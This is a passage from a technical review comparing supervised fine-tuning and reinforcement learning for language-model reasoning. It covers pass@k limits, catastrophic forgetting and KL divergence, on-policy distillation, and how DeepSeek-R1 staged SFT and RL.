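However, the two models in this comparison differed in more than their training method. DeepSeek's fine-tuned model learned from a much stronger teacher that had gone through RL, while the RL version learned only from its own attempts, each marked right or wrong. A fairer conclusion is that a model can learn more from a stronger model's detailed solutions than from marks on its own attempts.

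The two models also had different token limits. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens, whereas they let the model fine-tuned on R1's traces write up to 16,000. Some problems may need more working than the base model's limit allows. But they also report that the code released by Yue and colleagues capped every model at 4,096 tokens, although Yue's paper gives a limit of 16,384. That cap would have hurt the model with the long traces most, so its measured advantage may be too small.

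The student may also have gained knowledge rather than reasoning ability. Yu and colleagues cite a study arguing that SFT mainly adds knowledge of the task and may even weaken reasoning. If a student learned a theorem from its teacher's traces, it would solve new problems and its pass@k would rise, just as if it had learned a new method of search.

### Counting different solutions

Matsutani and colleagues studied how training changes the solutions themselves. They compared base models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions trained by RL, by SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and by SFT followed by RL. For each problem in three sets of competition mathematics, they sampled 256 answers per model, grouped answers with heavily overlapping text, and counted the groups separately for correct and wrong answers.

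RL sharply reduced the number of different wrong solutions and usually reduced the number of different correct ones too. SFT increased the number of different correct solutions but kept many of the wrong ones. The results were similar in programming and with another measure of overlap. There were exceptions, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose number of different correct solutions rose after RL.

These counts depend partly on accuracy. A model with 200 correct answers out of 256 can produce more groups than a model with ten simply because it has more answers to sort, so some of the widening after SFT would follow from any rise in accuracy. The narrowing after RL is more telling because the RL models had more correct answers, yet those answers fell into fewer groups. Textual overlap is also a rough guide to method, since two answers can use the same idea in different words.

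The researchers did not give SFT and RL the same training data, and most of the models came from different developers. As a partial check, they fine-tuned the smallest base model on 1,000 traces from the *s1* project, with one trace per problem. The number of different correct solutions rose again, so this increase does not require training on many solutions to each problem.

A second analysis followed individual steps. Matsutani and colleagues split the answers into sentences, sorted the sentences from all four versions into 2,000 clusters by meaning, and treated each cluster as a step. They then ranked the steps by how often a model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank:

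frequency of the step at rank R ∝ e^(−λR)

RL made the decay rate λ about 2.5 times as large, while SFT cut it to about a third. If the step at rank 100 occurs 37% as often as the most common step in the base model, it would occur about 8% as often after RL and about 72% as often after SFT. RL concentrates a model's reasoning on a few frequently used steps, while SFT on a strong teacher's traces spreads it over many.

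### Combining known skills

A model might have every skill that a problem needs and still be unable to combine them. Teaching it to combine them would make harder problems solvable without adding any individual skill, and researchers have claimed that both methods can do this.

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested supervised training in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, using an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. A small Transformer learned single facts, such as "Chopin was born in Poland" and "the capital of Poland is Warsaw", and some two-step facts, such as "the capital of Chopin's country of birth is Warsaw". The test included pairs of relations that never occurred together in training, although the model had learned each of the single facts involved.

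When the training answers gave only the final entity, the model eventually learned to correctly answer new questions with familiar pairs of relations, but it failed on unfamiliar pairs even after millions of training steps. When the answers also named the middle entity, here Poland, the model learned the familiar pairs almost perfectly in about 4,000 training steps and solved questions with unfamiliar pairs too. For familiar pairs, the researchers could also read the middle entity from an earlier layer of this model, the third of eight instead of the fifth.

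Yu and colleagues count this as evidence of genuine reasoning. It refutes the idea that a model trained on fixed references can only repeat the combinations it has seen. But the task is very simple, because writing out the middle step turns one hard question into two lookups, much as written planning did in the path-finding puzzle. The experiment also differs from ordinary SFT because Yao and colleagues define the training loss so that the model continues from its own middle answer, whereas teacher forcing would supply the correct one. They did not compare their method with RL.

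Experiments suggest that RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills, but perhaps not create it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. One model's SFT data included chains of two problems, while another's contained only individual problems. Both models then received RL on chains of three to five. RL helped the first model solve the longer chains but did not help the second, even though it could solve each problem separately. *Select and Improve* notes, however, that in an earlier study RL did teach a model to combine skills it had only learned separately.

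The choice of RL problems also matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), RL on tasks that mix several skills clearly improved performance on such tasks, while RL on the separate skills gave little or no gain. The difficulty was in switching between skills, because the model has to turn the output of one skill into a suitable input for the next, a step that training on separate skills does not include.

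Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that SFT on traces combining several skills provides the material that RL then separates into reusable parts and recombines for new tasks. They also found that training on combined traces generalised better than training on the parts alone. If they are right, the ability to solve new problems can't be credited to either method alone.

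### Longer training and curricula

Another reply in defense of RL is that the early experiments stopped too soon or chose their problems badly. The best-known example of longer training is ProRL, a 2025 project that ran 2,500 steps of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. Its developers concluded that prolonged RL can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model given much more RL would eventually overtake its base model, but in their run more steps made pass@256 worse. Training time alone therefore probably doesn't explain the different results, and the choice of problems and the controls on training may matter more.

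The curriculum approach starts from the problems on which every attempt fails. GRPO learns nothing from these, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give the model a foothold first. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

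If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.8% chance of including a correct one. If the success rate is 5%, that chance is about 34%. A small rise in the success rate can therefore turn a useless problem into one that RL can learn from.

In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model barely solved or did not solve. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher-written traces for problems near the limit of what it could solve, and finally ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, they tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 256 tries, averaged across the three tests.

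| Starting model | Before training | After plain RL | After curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. The effect of plain RL varied widely by model, from a gain of 14 points for Qwen3-8B to a loss of 15 for the Llama model. So the finding that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve does not hold for every model, even without a curriculum.

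The title credits RL with the gain, but every round began with SFT on a teacher's solutions. A few dozen traces are not negligible, since ten solutions greatly improved the single-try accuracy of some Qwen models. Cai and colleagues did not report results for SFT on the same traces without RL, so we cannot tell how much RL contributed. Their results fit the title's claim no better than they fit the view that SFT makes new problems solvable and RL makes the model solve them reliably.

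Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The last model in the table had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first try and only 16.7% within 256 tries. A tight limit on response length could produce such scores by cutting off long traces before they reach an answer. Cai and colleagues do not state their limit. If it was low, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within it.

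### What pass@k leaves out

Both sides of this dispute treat a problem as out of reach if a model fails all k tries, but failing every try does not mean that success is impossible. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 failures we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1.2%. When training turns an unsolved problem into a solved one, it may have taught the model a new method or raised the success rate from one in ten thousand to one in twenty. The same uncertainty applies to gains from SFT on a stronger model's traces.

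At the other extreme, pass@k gives a model full credit for solutions it almost never finds. If a model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, its pass@1024 is about 95%. Someone still has to pick the correct answer out of more than a thousand, which is easy for a program with test cases but not for a long proof. Cai and colleagues also cite researchers who judged the reasoning as well as the final answer and came to a more favourable view of RL. Checking the reasoning excludes lucky guesses, but it requires a reliable judge.

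Pass@k on short problems can also miss an advantage that appears only in long ones. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Given 100 tries at a single step, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, so its pass@100 would be about the same as that of an RL model that gets each step right 90% of the time. On the whole task, if the steps are independent and nobody checks them along the way, the RL model succeeds about 35% of the time and the base model once in ten billion attempts. Training a model to do more reliably what it can already do can therefore make longer problems solvable in practice. The model must still be able to get from one step to the next, which is where RL on separate skills fell short.

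All these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used modest amounts of RL. The training run by Yue and colleagues shown above used about 460,000 sampled answers, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 2026, frontier models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the limits found in these experiments do not apply to language models in general. Those successes cannot be attributed to a particular stage of training, because the models had gone through several and also used a lot of computation while solving the problems.

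## Why training on the model's own answers changes it less

Most comparisons between SFT and RL change both the learning signal (imitation or reward) and the source of the answers. In 2025, researchers began to vary the two separately, mainly to explain why SFT on a new task damages a model's existing abilities more than RL does. They traced most of the damage to the source of the answers rather than to imitation itself.

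### What models lose when they learn a new task

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same accuracy on the new task. For SFT in mathematics, they used one correct answer from DeepSeek-R1 per question. On six unrelated tests, the RL models did almost as well as before. The SFT models got worse as they learned the new task, most of all when that task was mathematics. SFT on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off.

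*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the task it trained on and lost on average on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Model | Training task | SFT: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
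|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

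Some of these losses probably reflect a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. Training on ten thousand arithmetic puzzles is unlikely to fully erase a model's ability to converse, but it could easily make the model respond to every prompt as if it were a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed forgotten.

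### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ], summed over all answers y

The divergence between P and Q is zero when they are the same, and large when Q gives low probability to answers that are common under P. The researchers set P to the original model and Q to the trained one, and measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, using no data from the old tasks.

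The main test of this used a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into even and odd. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so the task has many equally good solutions. A single curve relating divergence to forgetting fitted both SFT and RL and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained at most 58%. For the language models, a curve based on divergence explained 71%.

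The earlier example with four valid methods shows why the choice of solution matters. The original model used methods A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and was wrong the rest of the time. Each trained model (P) in the table below always answers correctly, but some are much further than others from the original model (Q).

| What the trained model does | KL divergence |
|---|---|
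| Uses the four methods in their original proportions | 0.51 |
| Always uses A | 0.92 |
| Uses all four equally often | 0.92 |
| Always uses B | 2.30 |

SFT on a reference solution that uses B leads to the last row. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the first row, which drops the wrong answers and rescales the rest, is always the solution closest to the original model, and that RL converges to the closest one the network can represent. This is compatible with the earlier proof that RL without a penalty for drifting ends up using a single method, because the two proofs make different assumptions. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that each round of training fits the model's correct answers almost exactly before it writes new ones, whereas the earlier proof covers training by small gradient steps, which favour the most common method. Even if RL left the model using only A, the model would still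 be much closer to the original than after SFT on B.

If distance from the original network determines how much a network forgets, SFT should do as well as RL when its labels are close to the original network's own answers. For each digit image, the researchers calculated which distribution over correct answers was closest to the original network's, drew fixed labels from it, and trained a network on them with the ordinary SFT loss. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL.

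### Whose answers, and how fresh

RL also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely, which might be what protects old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | SFT | SimPO, which trains a model to prefer the correct answer in a pair |
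| The model itself | RL that ignores wrong answers | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row both caused little forgetting, even though RL that ignores wrong answers amounts to SFT on fresh correct ones. SimPO behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues also ruled out the penalty for drifting from the original model as the main reason for the low forgetting. Without that penalty, GRPO caused about as little forgetting as before, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

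The answers have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs, the model still forgot a lot. A small Qwen model trained this way on general knowledge lost 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 after GRPO. When they instead generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT reached at least comparable accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

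Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after the lab fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers, which should have taught it nothing. The lab attributes this to chance differences between any finite batch of answers and the model's true probabilities, which cause training to move the model slightly. The stored answers then no longer quite match what the model would produce, and the error builds up.

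A developer who has only reference solutions can still make them more like the model's own answers. Yu and colleagues describe methods in which the model rewrites a reference solution in its own way and then trains on the correct rewrites.

### The two directions of the divergence

The usual theory predicted that RL would forget more. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), where the target is the distribution behind the reference answers. RL with a penalty of strength β for drifting minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the original model π₀ reweighted by the reward:

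π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert explains that, in practice, SFT uses samples from the target, while RL uses samples from the model.

Suppose the target uses two kinds of answer equally often, while the model uses them 98% and 2% of the time. KL(target ‖ model) is then 1.27, and KL(model ‖ target) is 0.60. If the model stopped using the second kind, the first divergence would become infinite, while the second would rise only to 0.69. SFT should therefore push the model to produce both kinds of answer, while RL lets it drop one.

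Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show why this reasoning fails. They represented answers as points on a line and the target as two bell curves, or modes. The mode with 75% of the probability represented old abilities, and the other represented the new task. At first, their model was a single bell curve sitting on the old mode, so it could learn the new task only by moving away from that mode. In this case, RL caused more forgetting than SFT. When the model's overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT.

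In the next version of the experiment, the model had two modes of its own, one near the old abilities and one partway to the new task. RL moved the second mode to the new task and left the first almost unchanged. SFT stretched the second mode and shifted probability to it from the first, and the first mode's overlap with the old abilities fell by 0.12. This version is more realistic because a pretrained language model has many abilities.

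But the SFT data in this simulation comes only from the new task, so nothing in it keeps the old mode in place. Developers often mix in other data to preserve what a model can already do. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents alone, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data that the model had written itself, the score fell only to 79%. In the simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the model's second mode started further from the new task.

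Chen and colleagues also dispute that the distance a model moves in training determines how much it forgets. Across their smaller models, the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained one Qwen model on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers moved it three times as far as SFT on its own answers, but its performance on other tasks fell slightly less. GRPO on Countdown moved the same model further than either and did almost no harm. KL divergence may therefore help to compare training runs on one task, but it predicts forgetting poorly across tasks.

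### Features that training adds or strengthens

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference inside the network. They trained copies of two Qwen base models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or GRPO. They then compared the models with a crosscoder, which breaks down the internal activity of several models into a shared list of features and shows how strong each feature is in each model.

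The base and trained models shared most features. But SFT added many that were nearly exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and some of the base model's features almost disappeared. The new features formed early, and many of the 50 most distinctive ones stayed in the top 50 throughout training. RL added fewer and weaker features, and its top 50 kept changing until late in training.

To find the features behind RL's gains in other subjects, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests outside mathematics, which left 50 features for one model and 16 for the other. Switching these off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the errors. They conclude that the base models already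 had the knowledge but did not activate it.

This conclusion is too strong, because the base model had failed every question in the sample, so no disturbance could lower its score. One further test, on everyday physics, has two options per question, so a model that switched its answers at random would correct half of its errors. Amplification corrected about 30%. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

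The experiment also does not separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of where the answers came from. SFT used traces from Qwen3-32B and a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's, while RL used the model's own attempts. Either difference could explain why SFT changed more features.

### When checking is easier than writing

Forgetting aside, it is not obvious why a model should learn more from its own answers than from good examples. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied this question using human preferences, where people choose the better of two answers. A developer can train the model directly to favour the chosen answers, or first train a reward model on the same choices and use it to rank new answers that the model writes. The second route adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under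 idealised conditions, both routes lead to the same model.

But in experiments on summarising online posts, a judge preferred summaries from the second route more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. Both routes used the same human choices, starting model and update rule. The researchers ruled out several explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts for new answers barely helped.

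The remaining explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires knowing that it must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while producing a route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model can learn a simple rule from fewer examples, and RL then only has to search among models that score well under that rule.

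If this is right, RL's advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. The advantage shrank to about one point when summaries were only two words long, and it disappeared when summaries were scored by how many words they shared with one particular reference summary. In the second case, checking a summary would require the reference, and a model that had the reference could copy it. The first result has another possible explanation, since two words leave little room for mistakes to compound, but the second test used summaries of normal length.

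Mathematics with known answers is an even clearer case, because comparing two numbers is much easier than solving the problem. Checking also gives the model new information about which of its own attempts worked. The theory still predicts that enough good examples would close the gap, which is consistent with Hou's result that SFT transferred about as well as RL when trained on as many answers.

### On-policy distillation

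On-policy distillation combines imitation with the model's own answers. As Thinking Machines Lab describes it, each round has four steps:

1. The student, the model in training, writes an answer.
2. The teacher, usually a stronger model, reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets a score, log π_teacher − log π_student.
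4. An RL update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new answers.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.30. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +0.69. In the lab's example, the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic, without noticing that the ice melts. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed from what came before. GRPO would instead give every token in the answer the same advantage.

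This extra detail makes training cheaper. The lab quotes these results from the developers of Qwen3:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised that to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would take two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this estimate extrapolates a trend and leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. In another test, RL took 70 steps to improve a base model, and distilling the improved model back into the original took fewer than ten. Most of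 the computation in RL seems to go into finding a good strategy, which another model can then learn quickly.

The method can also repair forgetting. After training on 70% company documents and 30% chat, Qwen3-8B answered 36% of questions about the company correctly and scored 79% on instruction following. Distillation from its earlier version then raised these scores to 41% and 83%.

On-policy distillation does not reward correct answers. The student only learns to match a teacher, one token at a time, yet it did better than with RL. This is strong evidence against blaming imitation or token-by-token training for the weaknesses of SFT. On-policy distillation uses the other direction of the KL divergence, so this result alone can't rule out the ordinary next-token loss as a cause. But Chen and colleagues kept that loss when they regenerated the answers each epoch, and most of the forgetting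 disappeared. The weaknesses come mainly from training on a fixed set of answers that the model would not have written.

SFT on another model's answers is still useful because it can get a model to start using steps it would otherwise never try. Both distillation runs that reached 70% or more on AIME had started with this kind of SFT.

A developer without a stronger teacher can use the model itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the student answers a question without seeing a demonstration, and a copy of the same model that has seen one acts as the teacher. The method gave higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT on demonstrations, with much less forgetting, and one model could learn several skills in sequence.

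On-policy self-distillation does not work everywhere. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that write long traces, giving the teacher the solution to each problem. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% of its previous level. One possible reason is that a teacher given the solution has little need to check a result or try another approach, so its scores may discourage these steps in a student that needs them.

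## How developers choose between the two methods and put them in order

Developers usually use both methods. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, trained with RL alone, and R1, trained with two rounds each of SFT and RL. Running SFT before RL has since become common. The harder decisions are how much SFT to do before RL, whose answers to use for it, and whether to combine the two methods in a single stage.

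### What each stage of DeepSeek-R1 added

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but it mixed languages in its traces and was worse than its own base model at following instructions, with a score of 46.6% compared with 58.6%. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand readable long traces.
2. RL on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
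3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, which combined correct answers sampled from the model with writing and other tasks.
4. RL on reasoning problems and general requests. For the general requests, reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety took the place of the checkers.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek could use reward models in the last stage only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust. The table gives percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1*.

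| Model | Following instructions | AIME 2024 | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| R1 after stage 1 (SFT) | 71.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 after stage 2 (RL) | 72.0 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| R1 after stage 3 (SFT) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 (RL) | 83.3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

SFT accounted for much of R1's improvement in reasoning as well as its readability. Stage 1 started from the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, and a few thousand traces brought it to 59.0%. R1 was still 19 points behind R1-Zero at that point, but well above the 39.2% of DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base.

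However, the reasoning in those traces came from RL. DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the base model on reasoning that another copy had learned through RL.

Even R1-Zero, the best-known example of RL without SFT, relied on earlier next-token training on existing solutions. Its base model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

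DeepSeek also compared the two methods on a smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The version fine-tuned on the large model's traces, which scored 72.6% on AIME, did better than the same base model trained directly with RL. This favours SFT for developers who already have a teacher like R1, but someone has to train that teacher first.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a starting point

GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. If the success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts rises from about 0.8% to 34%.

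Each R1-Zero training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. If the success rate on every question were 0.1%, only about one question every two steps would give any training signal, and the other roughly 1,000 answers in those two steps would be wasted. At 5%, about 18 of the 32 questions in each step would give a signal.

The signal also weakens when problems become too easy. At a success rate of 99%, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones only about 8% of the time. SFT before RL should therefore maximize the number of problems the model sometimes but not always solves, rather than its average accuracy.

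DeepSeek could skip SFT for R1-Zero because its base model was probably already in this range on many problems. The base model averaged 15.6% on AIME. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer.

Other models start much lower. Zhang and colleagues used the same RL procedure to train four Qwen3 base models on logic puzzles, with and without prior SFT on about 100,000 correct answers from a tuned Qwen3-8B. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 8.0% of new puzzles with RL alone and 49.5% with SFT first. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 15.0% and 53.3%, respectively.

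A model can also fail to earn rewards because it doesn't answer in the required form. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to recognise hateful and propagandistic memes. Without SFT first, GRPO brought only limited benefits, because the model had to learn the output structure and the classification at the same time. When a model only needs to learn the form, very little SFT may be enough, as the experiment with eight three-line sums suggested.

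### How fine-tuning can spoil the start

At many companies, one team handles SFT and passes the model with the best test scores to another team for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is the right model to choose. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after SFT and after RL.

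For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. The best model after SFT was usually not the best after RL, for two main reasons:

- Repeating the same examples for more epochs kept raising the score after SFT but left less room for RL to improve the model. In one comparison, eight epochs gave a better score than two after SFT and a worse one after RL.
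- Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote. After RL, those models did worse than models trained on solutions of mixed length.

Some repetition still helped. With the same amount of SFT, two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

Kang and colleagues then looked for measurements that would predict the outcome without an RL run. One was the SFT loss on examples held out of training. With many epochs, this loss rises even while accuracy improves, because the model becomes overconfident. If the probability of a reference token falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, although the model would rarely choose it in either case. An overconfident model also tries fewer alternatives during RL.

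The other measurement was pass@64, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The table shows how well each measurement predicted the ranking of models after RL, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Measured after SFT | Llama, different training settings | Mistral, different training settings | Llama, different data | Mistral, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single try | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
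| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Developers cannot use held-out loss to compare models trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how closely the held-out text resembles each dataset. Pass@64 works whether the models were trained on the same dataset or different ones, but it requires at least 64 answers per problem. This still takes much less compute than the RL runs in this study, which took up to five days each.

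Neither measurement is always reliable. Pass@k did not rank the SFT losses consistently in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* reports that training and test loss failed to identify the best point to stop SFT. On the out-of-distribution tasks used to judge the models, performance peaked early in SFT and then fell, and RL later recovered some of the decline. A loss measured on familiar problems could easily fail to show such a peak.

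Qwen3-4B-Base was an exception in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. SFT raised its mathematics scores substantially, but the models all scored about the same after RL, and extra epochs of SFT lowered those final scores. The same base model depended heavily on SFT for logic puzzles. It was probably already good enough at mathematics, but not at the puzzles, for RL to work. Whether SFT should come first therefore depends on both the model and the task.

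### Fine-tuning designed for what follows

The simplest remedy is to stop SFT earlier. In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can drift too far from its base model even before it overfits in the usual sense. They recommend choosing the version whose answers vary most, measured by how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens or by how little its answers overlap. On mathematics problems, these versions did better after RL than the versions with the highest accuracy. Their loss function, AESL, applies the same idea to individual tokens and short passages, and improved results further.

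Another remedy is to change the SFT target. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that ordinary SFT removes the variety that RL needs. Their target makes the reference more likely but preserves the relative probabilities of the alternatives. In the example with four valid methods, if the reference used B, training would make B more likely, and A would stay eight times as likely as C.

PEAR, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, instead changes how much each token counts. The weight of a token depends on the rest of the reference solution after it:

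Gₜ = γ^(T−t) × Πⱼ [ π_student(yⱼ) / π_teacher(yⱼ) ], with j from t + 1 to T

Here T is the length of the solution, and γ, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Suppose the teacher follows token A with B and C, giving them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the student would give them 0.1 and 0.2. The product of the ratios is then 0.02 / 0.72, or about 0.03, so the loss on A almost disappears. Teaching the student to start a path is of little use if it would not continue that path during RL. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio so that one later token can lower the weight by at most about 8%, and only longer mismatches have a large effect.

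On the logic puzzles, PEAR raised the score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 5 to 10 points for the other three. In mathematics, three of the four models gained 4 to 6 points on average. The fourth, a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces, gained 25 points. With ordinary SFT and RL, it had scored only 1% on AIME 2024, which is suspiciously low for such a model, so much of its gain may come from avoiding damage caused by the ordinary training.

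Accounting for later tokens in the solution seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own ratio, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 30% on mathematics after RL, compared with 36% with ordinary SFT and 41% with PEAR.

Researchers disagree about which tokens to favour in training. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* attributes most of the loss of earlier knowledge to tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, and clips them. According to Yu and colleagues, AESL does almost the opposite by strengthening training on uncertain tokens. Neither rule can be right for every dataset, because unlikely tokens can be noise or new steps.

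A developer can also keep the same loss and change the training examples. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, added exploratory behaviour to the SFT data so that RL would have more behaviours to reinforce. Kang and colleagues cite this as a case in which a lower score after SFT led to a better final result.

### Running both methods at once

Separate stages have an obvious drawback, since RL gets no help with problems that the model still cannot solve after SFT. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed many mixed methods that use reference solutions during RL:

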